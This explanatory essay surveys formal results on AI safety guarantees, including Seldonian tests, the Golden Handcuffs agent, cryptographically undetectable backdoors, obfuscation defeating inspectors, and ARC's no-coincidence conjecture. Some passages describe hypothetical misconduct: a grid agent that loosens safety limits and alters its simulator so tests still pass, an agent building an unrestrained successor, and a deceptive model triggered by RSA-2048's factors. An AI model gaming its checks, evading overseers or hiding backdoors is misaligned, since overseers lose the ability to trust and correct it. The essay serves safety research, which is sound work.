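The follow-up replaces the separate phase with an assumption that the learner already has an estimate of the ideal checking rate for every choice. No estimate can be too low, and their total can exceed the total of the ideal rates by at most a constant factor. Making these estimates would require upper limits on risks as small as 10^-19, which no current method can provide for a large model. The follow-up still needs an arm that never carries any risk. A chatbot can often decline to answer, but a car on a motorway can't avoid all risk by doing nothing.

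### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what to do. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Plaut and colleagues first show that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They then give an algorithm whose shortfall and rate of questions both approach zero over time, provided the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The 1,000 policies in the earlier toy case, which the agent could learn with at most nine mistakes, form such a class.

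So an agent that can ask for help doesn't have to learn from its own disasters. But it is far from clear that a careful engineer's judgement about what is dangerous belongs to a learnable class. If it doesn't, the negative result may apply.

### Algorithms that can return no solution

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, aim for a weaker guarantee that is easier to achieve. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series. The user defines a measure g, which is above zero when a solution behaves unacceptably, and chooses a small probability δ. If a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns from data D, the algorithm must satisfy:

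Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of drawing data that lead it to return an unacceptable solution. A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the safety test.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper limit on g for this candidate, with confidence 1 − δ.
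4. If the limit is zero or less, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The test needs separate data because a candidate chosen for doing well on one set of examples usually does better on that set than on new examples.

Suppose a hospital allows a program to make a certain error in at most 5% of cases, and a candidate program makes it in 3% of the held-out cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, adds a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) for n cases. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the upper limit is 4.2% and the candidate passes. With 1,000 cases, the limit is 6.9% and the algorithm returns no solution, even though the candidate's true error rate may be below 5%.

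Thomas and colleagues tested their approach by predicting the average grades of 43,303 students in Brazil over their first three semesters of university, using their scores on nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women. UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work, gives the gap between these errors as about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. Two Seldonian versions kept the gap within the chosen limit of 0.05, with about 95% confidence, and never returned "no solution found".

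They also simulated insulin dosing for people with diabetes. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed changes that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could find a safe improvement with one to five months of data.

The guarantee in these experiments covers average behaviour, so a solution can pass and still fail catastrophically in a rare case. A user could define g as the rate of catastrophes, but the rule of three limits the lowest rate the test could confirm. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. If a company retrains its system every week with δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the chance of ever getting an unacceptable solution reaches 100% after 20 weeks. Thomas and colleagues suggest that other statistical tools could keep the total risk below δ however often the algorithm runs.

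### Why the guarantee lapses when the data change

A Seldonian test applies only to the distribution that produced its data. Suppose the hospital's program makes the error for 2% of younger patients and 10% of older ones. If 20% of patients are older, the overall rate is 3.6%, within the 5% limit. If the share of older patients rises to half, the rate becomes 6% and the guarantee no longer holds, even though the program hasn't changed and the original test was correct.

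*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial remedy called Shifty. If the user knows the future mix of patients, Shifty reweights the test data to match it. In the example, each older patient would count 2.5 times as much and each younger patient 0.625 times as much, which gives the correct rate of 6%. If the user knows only a range, Shifty uses the worst mix in that range, as in distributionally robust optimisation. If the share of older patients is between 10% and 35%, the worst rate is 4.8%, so the program could still pass with enough data.

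Giguere and colleagues found that models from earlier methods sometimes broke their fairness limits after such a shift, while Shifty's did not. But Shifty assumes only the sizes of the groups change, not how people within each group behave. The user also has to choose the right groups and a range of group sizes that includes the future mix. Like other methods that only reweight cases, Shifty can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the data.

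### An agent that expects the worst from anything new

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) try to protect against dangers that are missing from the data. They start with AIXI, a mathematically idealized agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. Each hypothesis is a program, and each extra bit in the program halves the hypothesis's initial weight. AIXI updates these weights as it observes the world, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

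Ebtekar and Cohen widen the range of rewards the agent considers possible. The real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but some of the agent's hypotheses include a reward of −L, where L is a very large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose.

The agent's value is the average future reward it expects, with earlier rewards counting for more. If this value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor, who can be a person or another AI system, takes control until the value recovers. If p is the probability the agent assigns to receiving a reward of −L from now on, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 1 million, a probability of two in a million is enough to trigger the handover.

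Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so the agent can learn good strategies it wouldn't try on its own. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step.

New kinds of action trigger a handover because the agent can't rule out that they are disastrous. For example, one hypothesis is that the world works normally until someone sends a file to an outside server, after which every reward is −L. Until then, this hypothesis predicts everything as well as the ordinary one, so the agent has no evidence against it. If describing the event takes 20 extra bits, the hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the ordinary one's weight. If L is large enough, even that small chance of disaster outweighs any possible gain.

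The theorem applies to any kind of event that a program can recognise from the agent's history and latest action. If L is high enough, the optimising part of the agent never causes an event of that kind unless a mentor has already caused one. The required L is 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises that kind of event and C is a fixed constant.

A single value of L covers every event that a short enough program can recognise, including disasters nobody has thought of, so developers don't need to know which event to worry about. In Guaranteed Safe AI, by contrast, somebody has to write the specification. The mentor only needs to know something safe to do, and doesn't have to recognise every catastrophe.

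Protection can also last beyond an event's first occurrence. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for that event, the optimising part can't cause it until at least the 37th occurrence.

### What the handcuffs cost

Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L needed. The proven limit on the number of steps with a safety handover also grows in proportion to L. With L = 1 million, a discount of 1% per step and an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 7 billion steps. The true number could be much lower. Because the limit doesn't grow over time, the share of steps with a handover approaches zero.

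The agent doesn't distinguish good new events from bad ones, so it can't be the first to achieve something that is easy to describe but beyond all its mentors. More adventurous mentors would help, but the guarantee depends on the mentors being safe, even when they take over in a situation they didn't create. A disaster may also consist of familiar steps, such as an ordinary email that persuades someone to do something terrible. If only a very long program could distinguish that email from harmless ones, the guarantee wouldn't cover it at any practical value of L.

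Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks the handcuffs. A mentor that later took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

No computer can run the agent as defined. The agent would have to consider every possible program, including those that run forever without producing another output, and no general procedure can identify all of these. Earlier work by Cohen and Marcus Hutter shows how to protect against events that a program can recognise quickly, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow.

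### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result about agents without such restraints. In its model, a designer chooses an objective in advance that imperfectly captures what the designer wants and scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The agent knows its environment and can find the highest-scoring policy.

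Here, a catastrophe is a result well below what an untrained system would achieve. An untrained humanoid robot would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen objective might rearrange the world to score highly on it, with terrible results for people. The threshold for catastrophe lies between these two outcomes.

The theorem gives a minimum amount of information that the objective must contain about the designer's real preferences if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

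information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as good outcomes become rarer. Roughly, D measures the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and 1/p is the number of alternatives the objective must cover because the agent can't achieve most of them.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective leads to a value of about 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, so the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a modest amount of training data. The numbers must be much more extreme for the theorem to show that a safe objective is impractical. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the objective might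 have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion that a safe objective is impractical depends on these rough guesses.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of such an agent managing the code for an electricity grid, with an objective that rewards reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the safety limits and changes the simulator to let its code still pass. The designers could fix this loophole once they noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list in advance.

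The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one blackout is bad would then teach the agent nothing about any other blackout. An extension allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value, but the groups are still independent. Human preferences have much more structure. For example, a rule against killing people rules out an enormous number of otherwise unrelated outcomes.

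Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capability can make an imperfect objective useful. For any amount of information, some combination of objective and capability limit makes the agent do better than an untrained one. Developers already limit their models in similar ways, by penalising changes from an earlier version or by stopping training early. But the proof doesn't show how to find the right limit, and the guaranteed improvement could be very small.

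The handcuffed agent also pursues a fixed reward, but it doesn't contradict this theorem, because Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that knows its environment and can use any policy. The handcuffed agent gives up control when it can't rule out a disaster. It is limited in how far it can depart from what its mentors have done, not in its intelligence.

### Applying the theorems to neural networks

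Developers can already use the Seldonian test on large neural networks, because it needs only the model's outputs on fresh data. It could help limit common harms, such as biased predictions. For rare catastrophes, it has the same limits as any other random testing.

The Golden Handcuffs theorem is much harder to transfer to a trained network. If developers trained a network to estimate its own expected future reward and hand over control when the estimate was low, they would have a guarantee only if the estimate fell in every dangerous new situation. They would therefore still need to prove something about the network's worst-case behaviour. KataGo's failure to respond in time to the cyclic attack shows how such an estimate could go wrong.

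Ebtekar and Cohen point to research suggesting that neural networks work well because they approximate AIXI's preference for simple hypotheses. If so, developers might be able to build a useful approximation of the handcuffed agent. But a network can match the ideal closely on ordinary inputs and still differ from it on the rare inputs where the guarantee matters most. Ebtekar and Cohen call for experiments to test whether an agent can be cautious enough to be safe and still be useful.

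The theorem about fixed objectives doesn't apply directly to most current models either. Developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, so the released model isn't explicitly maximising an objective. It might still behave as if it were, and Marklund and colleagues don't establish when such a model would be safe.

I think the negative result from Plaut and colleagues is the most useful lesson for developers, because it rules out a general guarantee for an agent that must learn about irreversible dangers without constant help. A guarantee needs a further assumption, such as a safe default action, prior knowledge of where the dangers are, or a mentor whose judgement the agent can learn. Developers can build agents that ask a person when a situation looks unfamiliar. They can also test how often those agents fail to ask, but if such failures are very rare, measuring them is another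 tail-risk problem.

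## Are there bad behaviours that no inspection could find?

Suppose a bank hires an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company could plant a backdoor that gets any application approved once somebody changes a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and sell this service to applicants. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this example and proves that the bank may have no practical way to discover the backdoor.

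Here, "no practical way" means no efficient test, where a test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proofs show that anyone with an efficient test for the backdoor could efficiently solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. A computer with unlimited power could still find the backdoor, and the guarantee would fail if the problem turned out to be easy.

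### Testing the model and reading its weights

In the weaker version of the result, the bank can only submit inputs and look at outputs. This version works for any model and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input that carries a valid signature triggers the backdoor. Without the key, no efficient search can find even one input on which the model differs from the same model without the backdoor. This assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography already relies on that assumption.

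Having the weights doesn't make it easier to find a triggering input, but someone who reads them may notice the signature check, as with the RSA-2048 rule.

In the stronger version, the bank can't distinguish the network from an honestly trained one even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple kinds of network, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the output layer. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but takes its random numbers from a rigged source. The proof for one kind of network assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and the proof for the other assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern planted in random data.

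In the stronger version, the same change triggers the backdoor for every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can use the backdoor too. The signature version doesn't have this weakness.

This result also limits verification. Suppose an honest company uses the same algorithm, and no small change to an input flips its network's answer. A sound verifier can't certify the backdoored network, because a small change flips any of its answers. If an efficient verifier could certify the honest network, the bank could use it to distinguish the two, which the proof rules out. So, at least for changes as large as the backdoor needs, an efficient, sound verifier has to return "unknown" for nearly all the honest networks, even though they are safe.

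### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank could try to disable the backdoor without detecting it, for example by training the network a little more. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors in the random weights would survive this. But they prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that gradient descent doesn't change it, which would protect a signature backdoor. The bank might notice that its extra training had no effect.

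Another option is to run the network on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This neutralises any backdoor that relies on changes to the input much smaller than the noise. A company that knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs larger changes, and adding more noise makes the network less accurate.

The bank could also supply the random numbers itself and require a proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm with them. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also doesn't help much if the bank is paying for the company's expertise, because then there is no agreed algorithm to check.

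### Scrambled programs

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions.

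Consider three programs of the same size:

- Program A always behaves safely.
- Program B misbehaves if its input solves a certain puzzle, but the puzzle has no solution.
- Program C misbehaves if its input solves a similar puzzle that does have a solution.

A and B behave identically, so their scrambled versions are indistinguishable. Cryptographers can also make puzzles for which nobody can efficiently tell whether a solution exists, so scrambled B looks like scrambled C. Therefore scrambled A, which is safe, looks like scrambled C, which has a backdoor.

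This threatens every method that reads only the finished weights, including transparency tools, verifiers and mechanistic estimators. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center describes iO as hiding everything about a program except its behaviour. iO guarantees less than that, but still enough to defeat an inspector in this example.

However, scrambled C only has to look like scrambled A, not like an ordinary trained network. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues say that iO alone would not make a backdoor undetectable to someone who has the weights. A buyer could refuse any network that looked scrambled, but that would work only if honest networks were readable enough to look different.

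### A game between attacker and defender

A monitor that runs while a model is in use has an easier job than the bank, because it only has to judge the input in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from an agreed class.
2. A random draw from the distribution picks the trigger.
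3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 50%, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function. The attacker knows the defender's strategy but can't choose the trigger. If the attacker could choose the original function f after seeing the trigger, it could pick one that already behaved oddly on the trigger and remove the oddity, so that the "backdoored" function would look completely normal.

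With unlimited computation, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender takes a sample of the suspect function's answers, small enough that it probably includes none of the altered inputs, learns a new function from it, and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a billion, each sample has about 200 million inputs, and the defender is wrong at most about 15 times in a million.

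This strategy takes exponential time in general. Christiano and colleagues show what an efficient defender can do for three kinds of class:

- If there is an efficient way to learn the functions in a class from examples, there is also an efficient defence.
- For circuits of reasonable size, which can represent any practical computation, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. This assumes one-way functions and iO.
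- For small decision trees, when all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to run the tree once.

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer. Only one input in 2^30 follows any given path of 30 questions, so in a tree with 1,000 possible endings, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of following a path that long. If the backdoor affects at most one input in 2^60, the trigger's path must have at least 30 questions in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A random trigger almost never has such a long path in the original, so the defender can flag any input that follows one in the tree they receive.

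Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its output. They hope a similar defence could detect the part of a deceptive model that computes whether the model is still in training, since this part should be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs.

But an example by Thomas Read shows that looking for rare activity can fail even without cryptography. In a version with 50 yes-or-no inputs, the original formula outputs "yes" if the last two are both "yes". The backdoored formula also outputs "yes" when the first 49 are "yes" and the last is "no". Written plainly, it has a part that checks the first 49 inputs and is active once in 2^49 random cases. Read found an equivalent formula in which every part receives every combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, so there is no rare activity to find. Rewriting the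 formula might expose the backdoor, but the defender would have to know how to rewrite it.

### Watching training instead of reading the weights

The Alignment Research Center also hopes to counter obfuscation with its plan to record structure during training. Christiano and colleagues point out that even in their proof about circuits, a defender with the secret key used to build the function could easily detect the trigger. The Center hopes the training record would serve as a similar key.

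In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center argues that training shows this is possible. Training selected the weights, so the information that explains them was available using no more compute than training took. The Center wants to start with an estimate that treats the network as random, then update it with everything that training used to change the network.

This seems to fit gradient descent better than it fits a dishonest supplier, because in gradient descent nobody is scrambling the weights on purpose, and the developers have the data, the starting weights and every update. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their iO construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense.

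A theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also suggests that gradient descent can't learn cryptographic triggers from examples alone. It covers attackers who teach a model a trigger rule only through the labels on its training examples. If the attack works, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from those examples. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard.

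Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and developers who face an unknown backdoor have none. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that chooses its own trigger. A capable model that knows the number RSA-2048 could decide, without any labelled examples, to behave badly only once it sees the number's factors. The Center mentions a model that picks a cryptographic puzzle it expects somebody to solve. Such a trigger would be infeasible to produce, but the model's decision and its check for the trigger would not necessarily be obfuscated, so someone who watched them form might recognise them.

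The larger difficulty is that a complete record of training is an enormous number of small numerical changes, which the Center can't yet turn into an explanation. David Matolcsi, a former researcher there, objects in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that the program building the explanation has limited computing power, and nobody knows how to allocate it. The program could easily neglect a check that never affects an answer during training.

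Monitoring training can also miss a backdoor that was there from the start. In Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger construction, the record would show the intended algorithm running on unaltered data, because only the random numbers were rigged. To guard against this, developers would have to generate those numbers themselves. If they start from somebody else's finished model, they have no record of its earlier training.

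### Does every absence have an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center's plan assumes that there is an explanation to record. The Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) tries to state this assumption precisely. It starts with the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that if an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect an explanation, though not necessarily a proof.

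The formal conjecture is about reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits and never send two inputs to the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit would send each to an output ending in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so we would expect about 1,000 such cases. The chance of none is about 10^-445, so a circuit with none must have some special structure. The simplest example flips every bit, which turns the final zeros into ones.

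According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program with two properties:

- For every circuit with the coincidence, some reasonably short piece of advice makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

This matters for proofs of absence because "no input of this kind gives an output of that kind" has the same form as "no prompt leads to a catastrophe". If the conjecture is true, all such absences in these circuits have short explanations that a program can check. Even a scrambled circuit would have one, which could be the original circuit, its explanation and the random choices made in scrambling it. Finding such an explanation in the finished circuit might be infeasible, which is another reason to record it before the circuit is finished.

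Such an explanation would still be weaker than a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first 10 of its 30 bits alone and scrambles the other 20. Only 1,024 cases matter, each with a 1/1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so about 37% of these circuits happen to have no forbidden inputs. The checker has to accept all of that 37%. If it does so because the first ten bits never change, it will also accept the other 63%, which do have forbidden inputs, so a developer couldn't treat its approval as a guarantee.

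If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, meaning that every true statement of this kind has a short proof. The Center doesn't believe that NP = coNP, but it thinks 99% is much easier because the checker only has to spot some structure that could cause the coincidence. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

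Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture as of early December 2026. In a discussion of the post, the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. A simpler version about counting triangles in graphs turned out to be true, but for uninteresting reasons. The Center says that if the main conjecture is false, it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

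### Does worst-case complexity make guarantees hopeless?

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that safety guarantees are out of reach for any highly capable AI. One of the paper's main claims is that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete, which is the counterpart of NP-complete for problems where the task is to show that no failing input exists. The claim generalises the hardness result for ReLU networks.

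Yao defends the focus on the worst case by comparing AI with other dangerous technologies. Society tolerates fewer accidents when each one could kill more people, so the acceptable failure rate for AI falls towards zero as AI becomes able to do more damage. Yao also claims that allowing a small rate of error doesn't make verification easy. The remaining choices are to limit AI's capability to what people can verify, to accept some risk, or to find methods that don't rely on verifying behaviour.

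This is a good reason to want a guarantee that covers every input. But coNP-completeness is about the worst case over models, and developers only need a method that works for the models they train. Factoring a 617-digit number is hard in general, but 1 followed by 616 zeros is easy to factor. Developers can likewise choose training methods that produce easy-to-check networks, and discard any network they can't verify. Certified training already does this for small networks, but it makes them less accurate.

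Yao also argues that safe policies have "measure zero", meaning that they take up no volume in the space of all policies. That would matter if developers picked policies at random, but things with measure zero can be easy to find deliberately. Whole numbers, for example, take up no length on the number line.

Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* proves that when enough people and AI systems have to agree, or they have to agree on enough objectives, no amount of computing power can reduce the overhead of reaching agreement below a certain minimum. This limit affects the choice of a specification more than the inspection of a finished model.

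Choosing models that are easy to check may still be difficult. The honestly trained networks with random first layers show that a training method can produce safe networks that no efficient verifier can certify, even when nobody involved is malicious. In that case the owner can rule out the planted backdoor by supplying the random numbers, without having to detect it in the weights. Deceptive alignment has no similar remedy, because a model could become deceptive even if every step of its training was honest.
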